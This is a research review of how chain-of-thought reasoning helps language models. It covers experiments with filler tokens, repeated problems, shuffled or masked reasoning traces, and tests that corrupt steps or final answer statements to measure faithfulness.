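*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) provides stronger evidence. The main test used 907 mostly easy competition problems. Greenblatt drew these from less familiar sources because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of the problems in several well-known sets without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the problem was followed by "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to 300. The model's reply already began with "Answer:", so it could not reason in words first.

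Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler and 51.0% with it. When the model could use 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it scored 90.6%. Filler therefore recovered

(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 0.13

or about an eighth of the gain. The comparison doesn't match the two conditions for length, but longer filler would not have closed the gap. Counting to 1,000 gave 51.5%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%.

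The choice of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a Latin-like placeholder text. Filler helped more on generated arithmetic problems, which were nested expressions with five to seven operations. On these, counting to 100 raised the model's score from 46.8% to 58.7%. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything else.

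Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models. For competition problems, the filler was a count to 300, and the repetition prompt included the problem five times. For arithmetic, the filler was a count to 100, and the repetition prompt included the problem ten times.

| Model | Competition: filler | Competition: repeats | Arithmetic: filler | Arithmetic: repeats |
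|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The older GPT-4o gained nothing from either, which fits the early conclusion. Opus 3, from 2024, was the first Claude model to gain measurably from repetition, so the ability had gone unnoticed for some time.

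Gemini 3 Pro's results were the most unusual. Filler helped it on the competition problems but lowered its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repetition raised that score to 68.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 13.6 points from the same filler on the same arithmetic problems, so confusion between the counting and the numbers in the expression can't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop. The baselines for Gemini and GPT models are less reliable than those for Claude, because Greenblatt could start the reply with "Answer:" only for Anthropic's models. For the others, Greenblatt put the cue at the end of the user's message, which did little to suppress reasoning when Lei and colleagues tried it.

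Repeating the problem adds no new information, but it isn't strictly filler. A model processes text from left to right, so it first processes the opening of a problem before reaching the question at the end. On the second copy, it can use the question to interpret the opening. That could be why repetition was the more reliable of the two, especially for weaker models. A gain from repetition alone therefore doesn't show that a model can use empty tokens.

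### Is it the filler or the prompt?

Greenblatt's standard prompt told the model that the filler was there "to give you extra space to process the problem". A reader objected that this wording might have signalled that correct answers mattered more than usual. If so, the gain would come from the prompt's effect on behaviour rather than from extra computation. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the wording and the filler separately.

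| Prompt | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| No filler and no explanation | 45.2 |
| Filler with the usual explanation | 51.1 |
| Filler with no explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| The usual explanation but no filler | 45.8 |

The gain appears whether or not the prompt mentions the filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found the same in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, using the word "pause" as filler. On four-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler that the prompt mentioned, and 80.8% with filler that it didn't mention.

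This check rules out the explanation as the source of the gain, but the filler itself could still act as a cue. For example, a model might behave differently after a long run of tokens because such runs come before a certain kind of answer in its training data. Greenblatt replies that counting, dots, lorem ipsum and repeated problems all gave similar gains, and that one would expect such different cues to have different effects. That is a fair argument for Opus 4.5, but a weaker one for models that respond differently to different fillers.

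### What happens at the filler positions

If filler provides room for useful work, traces of that work should be visible inside the model. Brauer and colleagues looked for them in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four kinds of question with known intermediate results:

- one fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
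- a letter in a name that the model first has to work out, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- a short system of equations with invented variable names

Each prompt included five worked examples. The table shows accuracy without filler and with it, in percent.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
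| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The largest gain came on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. The model has to multiply x, derive y from the product, multiply y and then compute the answer. This is consistent with the theory because four dependent steps fit easily into about 60 layers. Filler can allow more computation for each step, although it can't increase the number of dependent steps the model can perform.

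Filler also raised the score of Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason at length, from 31% to 46% on the equations when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning with an empty thinking block. With filler, Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition. On the one-fact questions, DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with the same tokens in their usual order.

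Brauer and colleagues examined what the filler positions held by passing the model's internal states through its final output stage, which turns a state into probabilities for tokens. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

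Where the intermediate values appeared in the equation task is also consistent with the idea that filler tokens give the model room to compute in parallel. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, one after another in progressively later layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison uses averaged visualizations from a single task, so it is suggestive at most.

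Finding a number inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Brauer and colleagues ran an intervention. As a model reads, it stores internal results for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers ran two questions that added the same number to different facts. Suppose the target question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus 93, which is 167. They replaced the stored results at the target's filler positions with those from the donor's. They left everything else in the target run the same, including the question about Mozart.

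The transplant changed DeepSeek V3's predictions, which it would not have done if the model made no use of the dots. Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th across 409 pairs. The model changed its answer in 35% of these pairs but switched to the donor's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were to some other answer.

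A further test with sums of two facts narrowed down which filler positions hold the information. Transplanting all the filler positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact had been easiest to read moved it up by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up by only 12 places.

These results show that the filler positions held information about the particular question and that the answer depended on it, but they don't quite show that this is why accuracy rose. With filler present, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attended much less to the question and more to the filler positions, which had already attended to the question. So the transplants may have partly disrupted information that would have reached the answer directly without the filler. Together, the transplants and the accuracy gains are good evidence that these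 models did useful extra work at the filler positions on these tasks.

### When one filler helps and another hurts

If extra computation were all that mattered, fillers of the same length should help about equally. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animals, colours, US states and the word "pause". They used each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to make the sequences about equally long. Each sequence was the same for every problem, so it couldn't carry information about the answer.

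When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the ranking of the fillers depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Fillers that helped most with no examples tended to hurt with ten, and vice versa. In one run, counting raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% with no examples but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. Random numbers and the digits of pi hurt with no examples and helped with ten.

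The ten-example half of this reversal rests on small differences. With 100 filler tokens, the effects of the 17 kinds had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples and 1.2 points with ten. In a separate run with ten examples, the digits of pi came out half a point below the baseline instead of above it. Still, the average effect across all 17 kinds was under one point in both settings, so for this model and task, which filler was used mattered more than whether any was used. A researcher who tested only counting would have concluded that Qwen3-235B can use filler if the prompts had no examples, and that it can't if they had ten.

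The effect of filler also depends on the task. With ten examples, every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with nested arithmetic, where its baseline score was only about 11%. For Opus 4.5, nearly all the fillers helped on both multiplication and arithmetic, and none hurt. The counting filler helped most, with gains of 10.0 and 11.2 points respectively.

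Some of the largest effects in the study have little to do with computation. Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the multiplication problems correctly with ten examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, "pause" lowered it by 78.9 points, and the names of animals or fruits lowered it to zero. After these words, the model dropped the short answer format of the examples and produced very long outputs. When animal names made up a quarter or more of the filler, the outputs grew so long that the server timed out. Accuracy fell to zero because the model stopped giving short answers that the test could collect, not because it lost the ability to multiply.

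A very large gain can be just as misleading. Counting appeared to lift Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. Users can't prefill the start of this model's reply, so Baherwani and colleagues asked it to count before answering, and it wrote out some reasoning in about 90% of cases. They had to discard those replies, but models tend to reason on harder problems, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average. The 11.2-point gain for Opus 4.5 is more trustworthy because, with a prefilled "Answer:", almost none of its replies contained reasoning.

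### Filler that cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the computation account. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems followed by counting as filler, with no worked examples, and blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them. The answer position could still read both the question and the filler. The model's computation at the filler positions was therefore the same for every problem.

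| Condition | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3 |
| Counting | 60.9 |
| Counting, blocked from everything before it | 60.7 |

Blocking the filler positions with a mask left the gain almost unchanged. If the gain had come from work on the problem at those positions, the mask should have removed it. The pure computation account therefore fails here, although the mask did not change the number of tokens or the amount of processing.

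A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is small enough to raise doubts, but accuracy also rose in other runs. In one set, whose lower baseline is unexplained in the study, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with counting and 48.8% with the same block. A test with ten worked examples and random numbers as filler gave 64.3%, 66.4% and 68.4%.

Something other than work on the question must have helped in these cases. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model spreads its attention, or may help simply by moving the answer further from the question. The filler could also cue the model to answer in a slightly different way, which would be an example of prompt format changing behaviour.

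Comparing filler before and after the question can't show whether filler helps Opus 4.5 by allowing more computation on the problem or by separating the question from the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues put "pause" after the question, multiplication improved by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 when it came before. Tokens before the question can't attend to it, so the model can't use them to work on the problem, but they also don't add distance between the question and the answer. Both effects would therefore be lost when the filler comes first. The mask can distinguish them, but outside researchers can only apply it to open-weight models.

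So far, the evidence differs by model and task. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the filler positions held facts and intermediate values that influenced the answer. In Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when it couldn't have held anything about the problem. If filler raises accuracy in a new model, an experimenter can't tell which of these explains the gain without running the mask. This also matters when filler is used as a control, for example to replace deleted words in a reasoning trace. The filler keeps the length the same, but it may have its own effect, which depends on the tokens chosen and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

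## Which parts of the written reasoning carry the gain?

Filler recovered only about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.5's gain on competition problems, so most of that gain probably depends on what the model writes. A reasoning trace contains intermediate results, facts, names, checks and connecting words in a certain order. Experimenters test which of these matter by changing one and keeping as much of the rest as they can.

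### Worked examples with invalid steps

Early experiments changed the worked samples in the prompt, not the model's own trace. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, samples with invalid reasoning. In one sample, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid solution is 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39, although the problem contains no 6.

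| Steps in the worked samples | Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 39.5 |
| Valid, but with the parts in the wrong order | 23.1 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 |

The invalid samples preserved 81% of the accuracy and 73% of the gain. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) similarly reported that illogical samples did nearly as well as valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, and better than samples with no steps.

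When text-davinci-002 answered correctly after invalid samples, its own steps were almost always valid, so these results don't show that a model can reason badly and still benefit. After samples about different problems, 15 of the 20 traces that Wang, Min and colleagues inspected were irrelevant to the question, and accuracy was lower than with no steps. The model could already do the arithmetic, and the samples seem to have helped mainly by getting it to write relevant steps in the right order.

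In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. They used GPT-4 to lengthen the worked examples in GPT-3.5's prompts. Lengthening automatically written examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 78.8%. Compressing the examples lowered accuracy to about the level of a prompt with no examples. One wrong step per example did little harm on arithmetic problems but more on coin-flip problems.

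However, the first test changed content as well as length, because the longer samples also restated the problem, set up equations and checked the answer. In the second test, the wrong steps were mild and left most of the content intact. One sample contained "10 + 8 = 48" but went on to "10 + 38 = 48", so it still included the correct calculation.

### Long and short traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid separated length from content by comparing traces from the same model. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. On MATH-500, a language model judged whether the plans matched without seeing the numbers.

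Comparing traces on the same question isn't enough, because a model may try different approaches to it. In an invented example, a model answers one question 100 times. It usually uses a quick plan that works 90% of the time, but sometimes uses a roundabout one that works 40% of the time.

| Plan | Short traces | Right | Long traces | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
| Roundabout | 5 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
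| Both | 65 | 56 | 35 | 24 |

Overall, 86% of the short traces are correct, compared with 69% of the long ones. Within each plan, however, long and short traces are equally accurate. The negative correlation between length and accuracy arises because the less accurate plan tends to produce longer traces.

This may explain the results of *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 traces per question from each of ten models but did not match the plans. Shorter traces were generally more accurate, as were traces with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps. The best predictor of an error was the share of steps in branches that the model had abandoned. When Feng and colleagues removed such branches from traces that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially. A long trace can therefore be a sign of failed attempts, which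 can also lower accuracy by staying in the text that the model reads.

Wang and Reid found that trace length had almost no effect on accuracy in most models when the plan was held fixed. The table shows the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Because the result depends on which pairs of traces count as having the same plan, Wang and Reid repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8.

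| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models not trained to reason at length | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The first group includes Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss, and the effect was within about a point of zero under both judges. The positive effect in the DeepSeek models is harder to explain. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such effect, so Wang and Reid attribute it to the weights that DeepSeek released. The estimate for models without reasoning training depends on the judge. On GSM8K, some of these models benefited from length, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

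A near-zero effect here means that spelling out the same plan at greater length rarely helps. This result doesn't show that a model would do as well with a strict limit on its trace, because the comparison excludes, by design, cases in which extra length lets a model drop a bad plan and find a better one.

Wang and Reid also had a language model label the text that the longer traces added, without showing it which trace in each pair was right. Elaboration and restatement were about as common when the longer trace was right as when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, both for the DeepSeek models and for the independently trained ones, and a count of reasoning-related words differed in the same direction. This is a correlation, and a model might check its work more often when it is already heading toward the right answer.

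### The same calculations in more words

In their other study, Wang and Reid rewrote traces instead of selecting them. One problem is to start with 6 toys, add 8, take away 5 and double the rest. The concise rewrite lists three equations, and the verbose one describes the same calculations in full sentences. Wang and Reid replaced the numbers in both versions with a placeholder, then asked the model to complete "The answer is". The numbers in the question stayed visible, so the model could still work out the answer but couldn't copy it from the trace.

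They tested four models on eight benchmarks and used two methods to check that a rewrite had kept the original reasoning. The verbose version did better under at least one method in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting a gain under either method is generous, and many of the individual differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Under the method that covers all eight benchmarks, the gains were typically 1 to 4 points, with large exceptions in both directions. OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on a task that involves joining the last letters of words, while Qwen3-30B lost 20.6 points on coin flips.

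The two methods for checking rewrites often disagreed. One was a program that extracted the calculations and scored each rewrite on six features, including length, and the other was a language model acting as judge. The table shows the benefit of the verbose version on GSM8K, in percentage points, among the rewrites each method accepted.

| Model | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +6.9 | +2.7 |
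| Qwen3-4B | +5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.1 | 0.0 |

The program rejected verbose rewrites more often than concise ones. It accepted 28.8% of the concise rewrites and 12.9% of the verbose ones that a shared rewriting model produced for GSM8K. The language model had the opposite bias. Overall, the program's estimates of the benefit from verbosity were three to four times as large as the language model's, perhaps because the program kept only the clearest verbose rewrites. When Wang and Reid used only rewrites that both methods accepted, the typical effect was about half its unfiltered size. Some of the strongest effects survived, but the weaker ones shrank to nearly zero.

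The gain also depended on which model wrote the rewrites. OLMo-2-7B gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own verbose rewrites and 4.1 points from Qwen3-32B's. Qwen's rewrites were also longer, so it is hard to tell whether their quality or their length explains the larger gain.

Wang and Reid then repeated the test with a harsher version of the number masking, and the advantage of the verbose rewrites typically grew to 3.24 times its original size. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They take this as evidence that the wording itself carries useful structure. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the effect of verbosity in ordinary traces. Without its numbers, "6 + 8 = 14" has almost no content, while a sentence about buying toys still indicates what to add, so the masked test is closer to comparing some content with none.

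A separate experiment with filler text gives the clearest evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. Wang and Reid took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, had Qwen3-32B rewrite them at several lengths, and cut each one off before the final calculation. Six models then gave forced answers, meaning they had to answer immediately from a supplied trace. A version of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answers. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. In every model, a 139-word version with real reasoning gave higher accuracy than the padded one, by 2.1 to 24.7 points.

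Mistral-7B showed the largest of these differences, doing worst with the 19-word version. Weaker models may need steps that stronger ones can fill in. In another test, Wang and Reid compressed models' own traces from about 300 words to 27 and found no detectable loss of accuracy. On StrategyQA, the longest versions lowered the accuracy of two of the four models tested. So a short trace with the right content can provide most of the benefit, at least when the model doesn't have to discover that content itself.

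### Scrambling a finished trace

Two studies from May 2026 tested how much the order of the text matters. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a complete trace. They then shuffled its sentences, its individual words, or short runs of consecutive words, and gave the shuffled trace to the same model or a different one to answer the question. They tested eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the table shows accuracy for one pairing, in percent. MATH-Hard contains difficult open-ended mathematics problems.

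| Text supplied | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| Words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Original trace | 84.2 | 72.3 |

Shuffling the sentences in a trace made almost no difference. Even shuffling all the words left a trace that helped considerably, and keeping three-word sequences intact recovered more than half of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. For mathematics, some model pairings needed five-word sequences to recover that much. Short phrases in a finished trace evidently contain much of what the second model uses.

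When Wang and Wei replaced the traces with Wikipedia passages of similar length and subject, the gain was close to zero, so text on the same topic was not enough to produce it. The result is also evidence against extra computation as the explanation, since the passages gave the model a similar amount of text to process.

The traces in the main runs still contained their answers. For one pairing, Wang and Wei removed sentences that state the answer outright, such as "the answer is C", from the traces for three multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy did not change detectably on two of them and fell by about half a point on the third, so the model didn't depend on those sentences. The rest of a trace can still make the choice obvious, however, by ruling out every other option. This control also did not cover the mathematics problems, where a final number survives word shuffling. Some of the accuracy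 with shuffled words could therefore come from the model finding that number.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, using AIME 2025 problems and traces from GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each model received its own altered traces and had to continue from "Thus, the answer is". Shuffling the lines left all three within about one percentage point of their original accuracy. Shuffling the words reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 62.2% but barely changed that of the other two. Replacing the words with random ones drawn from the same trace's vocabulary, in proportion to their frequency, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.3%. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, was nearly as damaging for two of the models.

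Order mattered more for programming. Shuffling lines lowered OLMo's accuracy on competitive programming problems from 55.9% to 46.3%, and shuffling words lowered it to 0.3%. This is unsurprising because a program's meaning depends on the order of its words, but it limits the earlier finding to tasks with short answers.

The answer remained visible in all these shuffling tests, so the models could have achieved the mathematics results by finding the answer and copying it. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found that three small models on GSM8K usually copied whichever number came last. Chen and colleagues therefore also masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's traces. The table gives the model's accuracy on AIME 2025, in percent. With no trace, it scored 4.0%.

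| What they masked | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Letters | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| The answer | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| The answer and letters | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| The answer and all other digits | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking the answer lowered the score by 18 points, but about four-fifths of the gain remained. In one trace, the last calculation is 21 + 49 = 70, so with 70 masked the model only has to add two numbers. The remaining gain therefore doesn't show that the model could redo the whole problem.

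The table also shows that the order of the lines matters more than the shuffling results suggest. With the answer and the letters masked, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by another 16 points. The words and the order seem partly interchangeable, since the model can do without either one but has more trouble finding the numbers it needs when both are missing. These results come from 30 problems with ten traces each, so small differences, such as the rise to 96.0%, are weak evidence.

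### Using a trace and producing one

Both scrambling studies supplied finished traces, so they tested only what a model needs to read off an answer, not what it needs to write the trace. In the shuffle of five objects, anyone can find the last row of a completed table even if its rows are out of order, because they are labelled. But a model filling in the table needs each row to write the next.

Chen and colleagues had to prevent the models from producing new reasoning during the test. Without a trace, OLMo solved 28.3% of the AIME problems when it could continue freely and none when it had to answer at once. An experimenter who allowed free continuation would therefore credit a damaged trace with reasoning the model did afterwards.

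The older prompt experiments come closer to testing how a model produces a trace, because the model wrote its own. Putting the parts of the worked samples in the wrong order cut accuracy from 48.5% to 23.1%. When the wording was out of order, many of the model's own traces also became incoherent. These results are compatible with the scrambling studies, because a sensible order can help the model find the intermediate results but matter little once they are written. *CRoS* (2026) proposes making finished traces depend on order too, by rewarding the model in training for traces whose answers become less likely when the steps are rearranged.

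### Values, names and checks

The evidence is strongest for intermediate values, at least in mathematics. GPT-OSS solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when only the answer was masked and none when all the digits were masked, so it needed the other numbers. How much it needed them is uncertain, because it scored 4.0% without a trace, which suggests that the placeholders themselves did some harm. Other interventions also support the role of intermediate values. Swapping one correct step for a wrong one in Wang and Reid's supplied GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, even though the final calculation was missing. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate results on two tasks and found that the final answers often changed in the way the new values implied.

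For factual questions, naming the right person or thing can have a similar effect. In a conference version of their paper, Wang and Reid used quiz questions whose clues are revealed gradually. Naming a candidate in the trace raised the log-probability of that answer by 12 to 17 nats (12 nats multiplies a probability by about 160,000). Competing answers did not become correspondingly less likely. A longer trace therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the name it brought up was right. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* also attributes part of the gain on simple recall questions to related facts in the trace, and part to extra computation.

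But a name alone doesn't determine the answer. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. The model must also have used other parts of the trace, and the three-word results suggest that many of these were short phrases linking a name or number to a fact about it.

The evidence for checking steps is weaker and depends on where the checks occur. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of these later passages confirmed that answer. The later passages together used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4–3.5 points of accuracy. Checks on individual steps look more useful. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), explicit corrections raised the share of correct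 steps from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original steps.

The two findings could both be true, because a check during the derivation can stop an error from spreading, while a check at the end often repeats work that was already right. But neither study removed step-level checks to see whether accuracy fell, so the evidence that checking causes part of the gain is still mostly correlational.

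## Do tests that corrupt reasoning steps measure reasoning or the stated answer?

An experimenter can look for the steps a model needs by damaging one part of a finished trace at a time. In the standard test, the experimenter makes some steps wrong (corruption) or cuts the trace off early (truncation), then forces an answer and measures

fall = A(original trace) − A(damaged trace)

A large fall suggests that the model relied on the damaged part. A small fall suggests that the model would have given the same answer anyway, so the trace may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect the steps that produced the answer.

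### The tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran both kinds of test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, made the model answer from the shortened trace, and recorded how often that answer matched the one from the complete trace. To corrupt a trace, they had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then had the original model continue the trace from there.

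The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A trace can change answers for better or worse, so these figures don't measure the gain from reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 15.3 points on AQuA. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, was the second most sensitive to truncation, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only 1.0 point.

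Lanham and colleagues noticed that the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the trace, so they avoided paraphrasing whole traces, which would trivially have led to the same answer. If an experimenter edits an early step and leaves the rest of the trace alone, the model can still copy the old answer from the end.

Some recent tests guard against this. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deletes everything after the corrupted step, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tells its paraphrasing model to stop before the final answer. Many tests now also use a graded measure instead of counting changed answers. For truncation before step i, *LIFT* (2025) uses

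log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

The graded version detects a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. But if the complete trace contains a final answer statement, removing that statement may cause part of the loss.

### Removing the final answer statement

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much the final answer statement matters. In the main experiment, Garcia gave models correct GSM8K solutions of at least four steps that ended in a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time, with edits such as swapping plus and minus signs or adding one to numbers. Edits to the last third also affected the answer statement. Garcia then repeated the test with a placeholder sentence instead of the statement. The table shows accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B, in percent.

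| Trace supplied | With the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third corrupted | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third corrupted | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Last third corrupted | 21.0 | 92.0 |
| No trace | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the score by 76 points when the reasoning included a statement of the answer, but by only 4 points without it. The results with the statement, taken alone, would suggest that the model needed only the final steps. Without the statement, corrupting the middle third had the largest effect, but it lowered the score by only 6.3 points.

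Late calculations may still matter despite the 4-point fall. In a solution of four or five steps, the last third may contain little besides the stated answer, so replacing that answer leaves less to corrupt. The small falls elsewhere may also reflect redundancy, since the model still had the question and the other two thirds of the solution.

The same pattern appeared on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 63 points when the solution ended with a boxed answer and by 3 points when it didn't. For Qwen 2.5-14B on GSM8K, the drops were 17 and 2 points.

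### Right or wrong steps with a right or wrong answer

Garcia also varied the steps and the final answer statement separately. In an invented example, a shop has 5 boxes of 8 pens and sells 12, so the correct steps give 28. One of Garcia's rules adds one to every number in the steps, which produces false equations ending in 29. If the wrong answer statement gives 30, the model's reply indicates whether it followed the steps or the statement. The table shows Garcia's accuracy results on GSM8K, in percent.

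| Steps | Statement | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 8 = 40, 40 − 12 = 28 | The answer is 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 × 9 = 41, 41 − 13 = 29 | The answer is 28 | 95 | 98.7 |
| 5 × 8 = 40, 40 − 12 = 28 | The answer is 30 | 40 | 35.3 |
| 6 × 9 = 41, 41 − 13 = 29 | The answer is 30 | 2 | 4.7 |

When the steps and the stated answer both give 28, the model can use either. When the steps lead to 29 but the stated answer is 28, the model can still get the right answer by copying the stated one, and both models nearly always answered correctly. When the steps are correct but the stated answer is wrong, the model only has to read 28 from the last calculation, but Qwen 2.5-3B gave the stated wrong answer 56% of the time. When both are wrong, 28 appears nowhere in the trace, so the model has to calculate it itself, which it almost never did.

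For Qwen 2.5-3B, a wrong statement therefore lowered accuracy by 60 points when the steps were right and by 93 points when they were wrong. Wrong steps lowered it by 5 points when the statement was right and by 38 points when it was wrong. Garcia concludes that the stated answer dominates, which is fair for these two models. But the models didn't ignore the steps, since correct steps raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 2% to 40% when the statement was wrong. Equations such as 6 × 9 = 41 are also easy to recognise as false, so a model may discount them more readily than it would a plausible mistake.

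The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the trace, but in only 2% when it came in a header before the question. The effect isn't limited to unfamiliar text, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed wrong statements at the end of its own traces in 69% of cases. Instruction training doesn't seem to create the effect either, since the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong statement more often, in 90% of cases.

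### Does the effect fade in larger models?

Garcia gave more models correct steps that ended in a wrong answer, and used a stronger wrong ending in some runs. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave that wrong answer.

| Model | Ordinary ending | Stronger ending |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98 | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 73 |
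| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30 | – |
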